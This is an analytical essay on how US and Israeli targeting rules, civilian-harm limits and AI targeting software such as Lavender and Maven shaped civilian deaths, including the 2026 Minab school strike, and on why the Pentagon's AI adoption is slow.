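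The law of war sets the outer limits. Troops may attack only military targets and must do what is feasible to verify them. They may not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, though the law doesn't define "excessive" with a number. Rules of engagement and targeting procedures turn these standards into steps that a staff can follow. In American practice, a planned strike goes through roughly five steps.

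| Step | What the staff does | What a commander can change |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | Analysts gather evidence that a building or person is a lawful target, and check a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals | How certain they must be, and how recent the evidence must be |
| Estimate civilian harm | Specialists estimate how many civilians the chosen weapon would put at risk at that time of day | Which weapons and hours to permit |
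| Compare the estimate with a limit | If the estimate is over the limit, the decision goes to a higher commander | The limit |
| Take legal advice | A military lawyer advises on whether the strike would be lawful | Which strikes a lawyer must see, though not the law |
| Give the order | An officer with the authority approves or refuses the strike | The rank required |

Several limits on civilian harm are numerical thresholds that trigger review of a strike rather than prohibit it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in *The New York Times* that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved all of them. The rule may still have saved lives, because planners sometimes choose a smaller bomb or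 a later hour to stay under a limit.

The estimate can also miss civilians because it relies on analysts having identified the target correctly. If a database lists a school as a barracks, nobody counts the pupils as civilians, and the strike may look so harmless that no senior officer reviews it. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) describes how specialist civilian-harm teams help with target planning and no-strike lists. Their work is one of the few ways to catch such a mistake before a strike.

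Troops under fire often can't go through all five steps. An officer calling for air support may have to identify the target, guess who is nearby and decide within minutes.

### What a higher limit does

A simple formula shows how the numbers interact:

expected civilian deaths = *N* × (*m* × *P* + (1 − *m*) × *B*)

Here *N* is the number of strikes and *m* is the share that hit a misidentified target. *P* is the average number of people at a misidentified target, all civilians, and *B* is the number of bystanders the commander accepts in a strike on a correctly identified target. All the figures below are invented, and *P* is set at 12.

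| Situation | *N* | *m* | *B* | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 100 | 5% | 1 | 155 |
| Higher limit | 100 | 5% | 10 | 1,010 |
| Higher limit, with software that halves misidentification | 100 | 2.5% | 10 | 1,005 |
| Higher limit, weaker evidence and more strikes | 300 | 10% | 10 | 3,060 |

Raising the limit from 1 to 10 multiplies the deaths by more than six. Better software then hardly reduces them, because a correct strike kills nearly as many civilians as a mistaken one. Under the limit of 1, the same software would have cut the deaths from 155 to about 128. In the last row, the commander also accepts weaker evidence, which produces more targets and more mistakes.

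The table overstates the effect in one way, by assuming that every correct strike kills as many bystanders as the commander allows. If correct strikes killed a fifth of the permitted number on average, the first two totals would be 79 and 250, so deaths would still triple.

### Iraq and Syria, 2015 to 2017

The American-led air war against the Islamic State began under tight rules. *USA Today* reported in April 2016 that since the previous autumn the Pentagon had let the campaign's commander approve strikes that put civilians at risk. Central Command, the higher headquarters, had previously made that decision. In several areas, officers could now accept up to 10 expected civilian deaths. A coalition spokesman confirmed to the Associated Press that a December 2016 directive let some coalition troops near the front in Iraq call in strikes without going through a central strike cell.

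The military's case for this was reasonable. Iraqi soldiers were fighting house by house in Mosul, and a delay in air support could cost lives. An officer near the front may also know more about a street than staff at headquarters do. A slower campaign would have left more civilians under Islamic State rule for longer.

Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, estimated that the coalition killed roughly three times as many civilians in 2017 as in 2016. It is hard to say how much the new rules contributed, because the fighting had also moved into the crowded cities of Mosul and Raqqa, where deaths would probably have risen under the old rules too.

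In the worst single case, on March 17, 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers on a Mosul building killed at least 105 civilians. The Pentagon's inquiry concluded that the bomb set off explosives planted by the Islamic State, and that nobody planning the strike knew people were sheltering below. A lower limit on expected civilian deaths would not have prevented the strike, because the planners would have estimated few or none.

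Pentagon files obtained by The New York Times describe similar mistakes. In November 2015, American forces in Ramadi struck a building after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object," which was actually a child, into a fighting position there. In early 2017 in West Mosul, an American aircraft hit a car that its crew believed was a bomb, killing seven civilians, including a family of four fleeing the fighting. Neither case led to a finding of wrongdoing. The Ramadi strike came before the 2016 directive, so the directive can't be blamed for it.

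### Israel's orders after October 7, 2023

Israel loosened its limits further and faster. A December 2024 investigation by Patrick Kingsley and colleagues in *The New York Times* found that at 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, hours after Hamas attacked, the military authorized mid-ranking officers to strike a much wider range of targets and to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often needed to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. They could sometimes risk up to five, and only rarely ten or more.

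An order the next day limited the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger to 500 a day. Commanders lifted that limit two days later. In November the military halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, but its rules stayed far looser than before the war.

The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said its forces had followed the law throughout. It argued that the war was unlike earlier ones because of the scale of Hamas's attack and because Hamas hid among civilians and in tunnels beneath them. This is a serious argument about military necessity, since it may be impossible to attack a fighter in an apartment block without endangering the neighbors. It explains why a commander might accept a higher limit for an important target, but it is a weaker reason to apply the same limit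 to thousands of junior fighters.

Airwars counted at least 5,139 civilians killed in Gaza in the last 25 days of October 2023. The effects of the new limit and of far more strikes can't be separated using this count. The higher limit and the increase in strikes are connected, because the same order raised the limit and widened the list of targets.

### Lavender

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of the Israeli magazine *+972* described Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza by scoring people on how likely they were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked up to 37,000 people, that a sample check had found it right about 90 percent of the time, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the first two figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked up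 to about 3,700 people.

Israel's military disputed this. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people troops could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues now think the 20-second check, which became the best-known example of automation bias in war, is probably misleading. In a footnote to their West Point study, they cite a later *Washington Post* report by Elizabeth Dwoskin and write that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect". They write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. A footnote is weak support for such a large correction, and they add that the controversy is beyond the scope of their article.

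The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Abraham had also reported that officers were permitted to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. Somebody also chooses the score above which the software marks a person as a target. A lower cutoff fills the target list faster but leads to more mistakes. A careful officer who spent an hour on each name would have removed some of those mistakes, but would still have approved strikes that killed 15 bystanders, because the orders allowed them.

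Lavender is weak evidence that soldiers trust machines blindly. It is stronger evidence that discipline doesn't produce restraint when orders are permissive, because officers could have killed thousands of civilians while following their instructions exactly.

### American changes since 2025

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths, after years of reporting on mistaken strikes. It called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians were (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. The teams that did this work lost 90 percent of their staff, according to Michigan Public.

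In February 2025, CBS News reported that President Trump had also relaxed the limits on who could authorize airstrikes and commando raids outside conventional war zones, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed the change. Current and former officials told Allam that the administration had widened the categories of people troops could target. No public document gives the new thresholds, so nobody outside the government can use them in a formula like the one above.

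That same month Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks" to a president's orders. Lawyers still advise on strikes. They may be slower to object after seeing superiors dismissed for that reason, though there is no public evidence that their advice has changed.

Hegseth gave his reasons to generals and admirals in September 2025, when he promised "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The argument is that tight rules get American troops killed, let enemies escape and prolong wars. Many veterans of Afghanistan agree at least that such rules get troops killed. The argument applies best to troops in a firefight and much less well to planned strikes on buildings, where waiting a day for another check usually endangers no American.

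The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The count excludes everyone killed in U.S. strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Officials told Allam that the abandoned program would almost certainly have reduced the toll. They know the work and may well be right, but nobody has measured the effect. The United States also fought an intense air campaign in Yemen that year, which would have raised the total under any rules.

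### Software in the targeting process

Decision-support software can affect every step in the approval process, from finding possible targets and matching them with weapons to estimating harm and presenting the results to a commander. Kahn and colleagues cite an exercise record in which about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. A smaller staff reduces salary costs and speeds up strikes, but it also leaves fewer people who might recognize a target as a civilian building.

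The Pentagon used Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Stanley (2026), testifying to Congress for the Pentagon, reported that the department's users had quadrupled and its daily AI data consumption had grown eightfold. Stanley described the software as a way to "amplify human judgment" and presented the war as proof that the approach works. The measures in the testimony cover speed and scale, but not how many recommendations were wrong.

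The speed does not by itself rule out careful checks. Suppose officers had to approve 1,000 targets in a day and each target needed 20 minutes of one officer's attention. That would take about 333 hours, or 14 officers working around the clock. A force as large as the American one could supply them, but whether it does depends on whether commanders require the 20 minutes.

There is also a good argument that software could make strikes safer. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorized fire, which hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by flagging contradictions in the data, but opposes letting a machine make the final decision.

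The evidence so far doesn't show that benefit. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased during Maven's early use in Somalia, with no sign that the software had reduced it. The software's effect can't be isolated, because Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017. According to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, human analysts were 84 percent accurate at identifying objects, while Maven was about 60 percent accurate, and below 30 percent in bad conditions. Those figures are too old to describe the system used in 2026.

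### The strike on the Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Pupils were in class that Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show at least six precise strikes inside the compound and a seventh on the school, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

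Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles. Amnesty International counted 156 dead. Airwars spent months recording the names and ages of the dead, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

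American responsibility is well established, though the government has not formally accepted it. The military's preliminary inquiry concluded within two weeks that the United States had carried out the strike, two officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). The visual evidence also indicates an American strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

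The strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list, according to a *Washington Post* report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials told several news organizations that the military had relied on old intelligence that still listed the site as part of the IRGC base. Satellite images from 2017 show a play area, so the building's use was not secret. The Decoder also reports that the people preparing the targets missed a note identifying the site as a school.

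A more serious allegation is that commanders knew the data was old. The Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts that warned when intelligence needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" while rushing to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike (earlier report summarized in Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has published nothing to confirm or refute their account.

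If they are right, senior officers set aside a working safeguard to save time, which is strong evidence against military caution. The time pressure was also partly self-imposed, because the United States and Israel chose the day this war began, whereas a Patriot crew can't choose when a missile arrives.

AI's role is the least certain part. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they saw as a common human one. They said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not create targets directly but works with Maven to find points of interest for intelligence officers. David Petraeus, a retired general, gave his opinion in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. The inquiry is unpublished, and the question remains open.

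The software's role in the strike may matter less than people assume, since a person could have approved it after reading the same outdated entry on paper. But software increases the number of such entries that can lead to strikes in one day. A staff with hundreds of targets to prepare has little time to look up each building on a public map, and an entry for a naval base beside other naval buildings would not have looked odd.

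The legal claims go further than the facts published so far. Amnesty alleges that American forces failed to take feasible precautions, which would be a serious breach of the law of war. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in court, where what the commanders knew would matter a great deal. Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law requires the United States to learn from the strike and prevent the next failure.

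President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was unsure who was responsible, and then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings, according to KTNV. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. But he also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated", and doubted that any report could be conclusive.

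### What happened afterwards

An officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial report on the strike in April. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published it or said when it would. By early July, Cohen reports, the Pentagon had also not ordered the usual detailed intelligence review. One official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Cohen's other sources said the two could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had shared what investigators learned with only a handful of officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Scott Sagan found that similar restrictions on information hindered learning in the Cold War nuclear forces.

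According to The Yeshiva World, Central Command strengthened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike and added more public information about civilian activity. The Pentagon and Palantir, the company that makes Maven, made dozens of changes so that the software can flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. These changes are sensible and address the right problem, but Maven still can't correct the official databases itself, and new warnings will help only if commanders don't bypass them, as they reportedly did with the old ones.

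Trump, like Hegseth's supporters in Congress, emphasizes that people make the final decisions. He told *Time* that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican, expressed confidence that a human is in the loop during strikes. Both statements may be true, but having people make the decisions would not have helped in Minab, where those people had reportedly been given faulty information and had chosen not to check it.

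Witnesses made a similar point on September 16, 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. They told lawmakers that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) names two human rights campaigners, two policy researchers and an ethicist, but nobody speaking for the Pentagon. The hearing therefore raised informed concerns but could not settle what happened in Minab.

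Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, has complained that Congress has set no clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations. A provision in the House's draft defense bill would begin to create one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require Pentagon guidelines for software that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Guidelines could require fresh intelligence for every target and a record of each warning that an officer overrides, but they would not by themselves limit how many civilian deaths a commander may accept.

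## Slow adoption: prudence or incapacity

New software may take years to reach a commander's staff, even though the commander can relax the rules of engagement in an afternoon. This slowness might only mean that the Pentagon is bad at buying software, though some people take it as a sign of caution. A delay protects people if somebody uses the time to find faults, or if the software is so poor that everyone is better off without it. Otherwise, the delay leaves troops with older tools, which have faults of their own.

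### What holds software up

AI programs in the Pentagon wait for several reasons, and most have little to do with safety.

| Source of delay | Why it takes time | Does it examine safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Officials have to agree on what the software must do before they know what it can do | Only if somebody writes in a limit on errors |
| Budget | The Pentagon plans its spending five years ahead | No |
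| Contract | Officials research the market, compare offers and get approvals | Not directly, but the terms decide whether the buyer can demand tests |
| Security authorization | Reviewers examine the software before it can run on a military network | It covers break-ins and leaks, but not whether the software's advice is right |
| Poor data | The services label and store their data differently | No, but testers need good data to find errors |
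| Scarce technical staff | Programs compete for a few data scientists and engineers | No, but the same people judge suppliers and test results |

Security authorization routinely takes three to six months or longer, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), which is far too slow for the Pentagon's 30-day target for new AI models. The review matters because an enemy who got into targeting software could change its recommendations, but even a secure model can mistake a school for a barracks.

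Testing whether a model works adds further delay when a second service wants to use it. Courtney writes that if the Air Force has certified a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy's testers do not have to look at the results before starting their own tests. Some retesting is wise, since a ship's turbine differs from a jet engine. But the services have no common standard for evidence, so they also repeat tests that are redundant.

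Skipping the slow steps can also remove a safety check. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) gives an example from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, a civilian body. Its officials reused an existing contract to acquire an AI tool for disaster planning in time to meet their deadlines. They then found that the contract did not let them require the supplier to test the tool after the purchase.

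A recent Pentagon instruction addresses safety directly. Since September 8, 2026, it has required a person to review any AI-written change to safety-critical software, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The organization responsible for an AI-enabled system must also verify that the system performs well enough before putting it into use, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The instruction is too new to have much of a record.

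### How to tell the two apart

If armed forces were slow to adopt AI out of prudence, they would take longest to adopt the most dangerous software, and bad test results would delay them further. If they were slow because they couldn't move faster, they would take about as long to adopt a program for writing memos as one for choosing targets, and test results would make little difference.

Whether officials stop after a bad result is better evidence of prudence than whether they adopt dangerous software later than harmless software. Targeting software is usually harder to build than a memo writer, so it would probably arrive later even if nobody cared about safety. An organization that is merely slow, however, has no particular reason to stop after a bad result.

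GAO's findings on AI purchasing mostly point to incapacity. Its auditors examined 13 purchases, four at the Pentagon and the rest at civilian agencies, and interviewed officials at five departments and agencies. Officials at all five described the same six difficulties: finding experts, securing rights to data, slow contracting, defining requirements, testing, and working out the price. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency, said that a contract under the standard rules could take two years to award.

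GAO's method partly explains that similarity, though. The auditors picked difficulties that most of the agencies had mentioned, then confirmed that all five shared them. This would have excluded a worry peculiar to armed forces, such as software attacking the wrong people. So the audit shows that the Pentagon has the ordinary problems of a large buyer, but doesn't rule out special reasons for care.

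In one case, the Army turned down a proposal for AI that would help crews of its planned XM30 combat vehicle find targets, citing the price of about $300,000 per vehicle per year. A refusal like this can easily look like prudence.

The Pentagon has also been slow to set rules for AI. GAO found in 2023 that it had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. In November 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department's AI office was still developing its AI strategy and policy, and had to act to ensure effective governance. In June 2026 the inspector general began checking which of its recommendations remained open, according to its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). Units kept adopting AI throughout those years, so safeguards were delayed more than adoption was.

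### A chatbot for everyone

The rapid rollout of GenAI.mil makes it hard to attribute slow adoption to incapacity alone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the service on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as its first model. It was open immediately to all service members, civilian staff and contractors, and could handle sensitive but unclassified information (Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). By September 2026 it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The Pentagon can evidently give almost its entire workforce access to software when its leaders want to.

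The next models took longer. OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, joined the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). If the testing caused the delay of about two months, the delay is a modest example of care with data but little evidence of care with wrong answers.

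The Army also withdrew a much smaller office tool, VECTOR, which a soldier had built. It was supposed to help troops prepare for promotion boards by drawing on past promotion data. DefenseScoop reported that the Army withdrew it for a "compliance review" and said it didn't have access to the sensitive records it was said to use. The decision may well have been right, but no lives depended on the tool.

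Armed forces can release an office chatbot quickly and still be prudent, because an error in a memo does less harm than an error in choosing a target. But for prudence to explain slow adoption, they must also hold back dangerous software until it works.

### The command networks

The Pentagon has spent years trying to link the services' sensors, weapons and commanders in one network, an effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. This use is dangerous enough to justify a long wait. If officials had paused the work because testers found that linked systems spread errors from one service to another, the delay would be good evidence of prudence.

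The known reasons for the project's slow progress are more mundane. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, blames grand concepts imposed from the top and the effort of connecting old equipment. The Navy, the Air Force and the Army each have their own version of the project. In May 2026 the Army brought contractors together at Fort Carson, Colorado, for a short, intensive effort to make their systems exchange data. The difficulty is not uniquely American, since Russia had a similar project for twenty years and has effectively shelved it.

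The delay may even have made troops less safe. Poor links between air-defense systems contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, although linking systems also creates new ways for errors to spread.

### How Maven got around the process

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, did not go through most of the slow steps until it was already in wide use. It began in April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved a small team to find objects in drone video with AI. Work wanted it in the field by the end of the year. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, insisted that the team not break the law but minded much less if it broke policy, the journalist Katrina Manson says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Manson, who wrote a book on the project, adds that team members described cutting corners wherever they could as they installed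 the software.

The software was first tried in Somalia, partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. It processed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it marked far too many objects. The operators disconnected it. A specialist in drone video then worked with them to adjust it, and during a live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

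Even then, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. Maven still spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of prudence, and the results are mixed. The operators stopped using the software after seeing it fail, as the prudence explanation predicts. The program's leaders kept expanding it. That was less reckless than the error rate suggests, since analysts were still watching the video themselves and might need only a glance to dismiss a false label. But the program had reached 60 sites without waiting for good results.

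Maven later became more careful without becoming slower. From 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System for targeting in 90-day cycles that combined programming, testing and exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed and got its developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. The program hired a separate company to test the software continuously. Most of the money came through flexible research contracts, and some suppliers started work before they had a contract.

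The system was first used heavily during the war in Ukraine. By May 2022 the corps was often passing "points of interest", meaning possible Russian targets, to Ukrainian forces. On some days it sent 70, and once it sent 267.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, took over Maven's imagery work in December 2022, and its part of Maven became a formal program in November 2023. In a February 2026 evaluation, the agency's inspector general found that the NGA had made significant progress but had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to develop first, according to NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

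On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the same status for the Maven Smart System, with a dedicated place in the budget by the end of September; the ceiling on Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). Commanders were already using the system in the war with Iran when he signed the order.

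Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven probably would not have grown so fast as a formal program. But she also said that the services do not really start organizing training and maintenance until a system has that status, which is why Maven had no formalized training. The informal start also hurt quality. NGA officials told GAO that, to get Maven quickly, the Pentagon first funded it without clear written requirements, and that they then could not hold suppliers to account for what they delivered. So people used the software in operations for years before the Pentagon completed some of the ordinary steps that make software safer.

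### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven, from Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps, is that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. That would mean a hundredfold saving in labor.

The evidence for the figure is weaker than its fame suggests. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise, but did not run its own trial. The comparison includes no count of targets, time per target or error rate, so "performance" could mean speed alone. Probasco points out that some details of a working military system are not fit to publish. The corps was also practicing, at most with live fire against practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

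Even if the two cells did equally well, AI would not deserve all the credit. Commanders in 2003 had fewer satellites and did much of the work by hand. The Maven Smart System also combines data and passes requests for approval up the chain of command, which would save labor even without machine learning.

Army leaders hope to go further, with units making 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 had to do that, and everyone in it worked only on those decisions, each decision would get

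20 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 72 seconds

of one person's time. If two people had to agree, they would get 36 seconds each. That may be enough to reject an obvious mistake, such as a tank icon on a lake. It is not enough to find out what a building is used for now.

### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine's forces work under far more pressure and change their equipment much faster. Their battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. According to CSIS, it then grew one application at a time as the war required, adding tools to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe and stream live video. Drone units and their suppliers often adapt the aircraft within weeks, because the enemy keeps finding new ways to jam them. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month.

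Russia has followed a similar path. Civilian developers helped create Glaz/Groza, software that Russian drone units now use, and the government is hurrying to build Svod, its equivalent of Delta. Drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides.

Much less is known about the errors that this speed has caused. CSIS reports none, and there seems to be no public count of failed updates, or of Ukrainian or Russian drones that hit the wrong people because of a rushed change. Both governments have strong reasons to keep such failures secret during the war. Units also abandon designs that fail, so outsiders mostly hear about the ones that worked. Outsiders can therefore see that rapid change is possible, but they can't judge from the two armies' record how safe it is.

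Ukraine's example applies only partly to armed forces at peace. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, so a drone that fails one time in five may still be worth launching if the alternative is sending a soldier. An American command in peacetime doesn't have that reason to accept the same failure rate.

### What waiting costs

CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous weapons and learning from every engagement, which the United States can't match by deliberating. The argument is partly right, since delay can also lead to deaths. But CSIS also writes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, though Russia has come closest. This makes Russia's lead look less certain.

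A former member of the Maven team made a more emotional version of the argument, writing that the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if Google employees' protests had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. Maven played no part in that strike. Software that spots people might have helped if the crew had overlooked somebody, but it would have been much less useful for judging whether a man in the picture was a militant, so the claim is hard to accept as stated.

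Waiting sometimes keeps a faulty system away from people it would harm. In the best documented AI case, operators in Somalia refused to use Maven's software until somebody had adjusted it. In another, soldiers later switched off failing algorithms. Both times, people acted because they had seen the software perform badly. There is no comparable public case in which a late budget or a slow contract kept out AI that turned out to be dangerous. Such a case may have gone unnoticed, because software that never arrives can't cause an accident for anyone to investigate.

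A rough calculation shows when waiting is worth it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new tool has an 80 percent chance of being sound, in which case it saves 10 lives a month. It has a 20 percent chance of being faulty, in which case it costs 10 lives a month until somebody notices. Testing takes *T* months and finds any fault. Without testing, a fault goes unnoticed for *D* months. Then

expected lives lost by waiting for the test = 0.8 × 10 × *T* = 8*T*

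expected lives saved by the test = 0.2 × 10 × *D* = 2*D*

Testing is worthwhile if *D*, the time a fault would go unnoticed in use, is more than four times *T*, the length of the test. If a fault would become obvious within a month, as it might with a scout drone, a test should take no more than about a week. If errors could go unnoticed for a year, as they might in targeting software, three months of testing is justified. Waiting three months for a budget line or a signature loses the same 24 lives as the three-month test but saves none, because a faulty tool still does the same harm once it arrives.

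A tool meant for war saves few lives until a war starts, so delaying it for testing in peacetime does almost no harm. Peacetime is therefore the best time to test. CSIS's proposal fits this reasoning better than its warning about caution does. CSIS would have the services try out autonomy now in their own training and exercises, where they control the conditions, and systematically analyze where it fails.

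## Orders from the top and competition with rivals

Leaders who think they are in a race will not feel that they have time to test new weapons, even in peacetime, which may be the best time to do it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to weigh the risks of AI "as if we were at war". Because that order came from the top, it is a good test of whether military hierarchy makes armed forces careful.

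### Why commanders hold back and states rush

The argument for caution is that commanders will refuse a weapon until they trust it, because one that fails or escapes their control may kill their own troops. This assumes that the people a failure would harm have a say in when the weapon is introduced, and that they can tell whether it is reliable.

A government that expects a rival to field a useful weapon first may hurry to adopt its own and accept a risk of accidents that it would otherwise refuse. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, asked in 2016 what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Stock exchanges had a similar problem when automated trading caused sudden crashes. Regulators made the exchanges install automatic pauses, but no regulator could impose the same on states.

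*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* accepts both arguments. Scharre does not think military AI meets the usual definition of an arms race, which involves defense budgets growing by more than 10 percent a year. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. But even a mistaken belief in a race can do harm. In *Foreign Affairs* (2019), Scharre had argued that the real danger was that this belief would prompt every country to deploy unsafe systems.

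A simple formula shows why beliefs matter so much. Skipping a test looks worthwhile to a government when

*pL* > *qC*

where *p* is the chance that a rival will get ahead because of the delay, *L* is the loss if that happens, *q* is the extra chance of a serious accident without the test, and *C* is the cost of the accident. Suppose that *L* and *C* are both 100 and *q* is 5 percent. If the government thinks *p* is 2 percent, it should test, because waiting has an expected cost of 2 and rushing has one of 5. If it thinks *p* is 10 percent, it should rush, although the weapon is exactly as dangerous as before. If its rival reasons the same way, both skip the test and neither gets ahead, so each has accepted an expected loss of 5 for nothing.

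Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, pointed out in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that each country may also suffer from the other's accidents. Deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents, and rivals who copy a new technology may spend less on safety. Danzig therefore expected the American pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and he thought keeping humans in the loop offered "little and declining benefit". He recommended that the United States work with its opponents on accident reporting and shared controls.

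Commanders' caution will probably outweigh the pressure to keep up with rivals when failures are obvious and hurt their own side, as with a missile that might explode in its launcher. That pressure will probably prevail when a lead seems decisive, the harm falls on civilians or stays hidden, and the people deciding are far from the front, conditions that software for picking targets fits uncomfortably well.

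The formula assumes that skipping a test gives a real lead, which is doubtful if the weapon then fails in battle. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines how the risks that states take depend on who is ahead and on how much performance they must give up for safety. For many weapons the trade-off is probably weak, because a drone that attacks its own side is both unsafe and ineffective.

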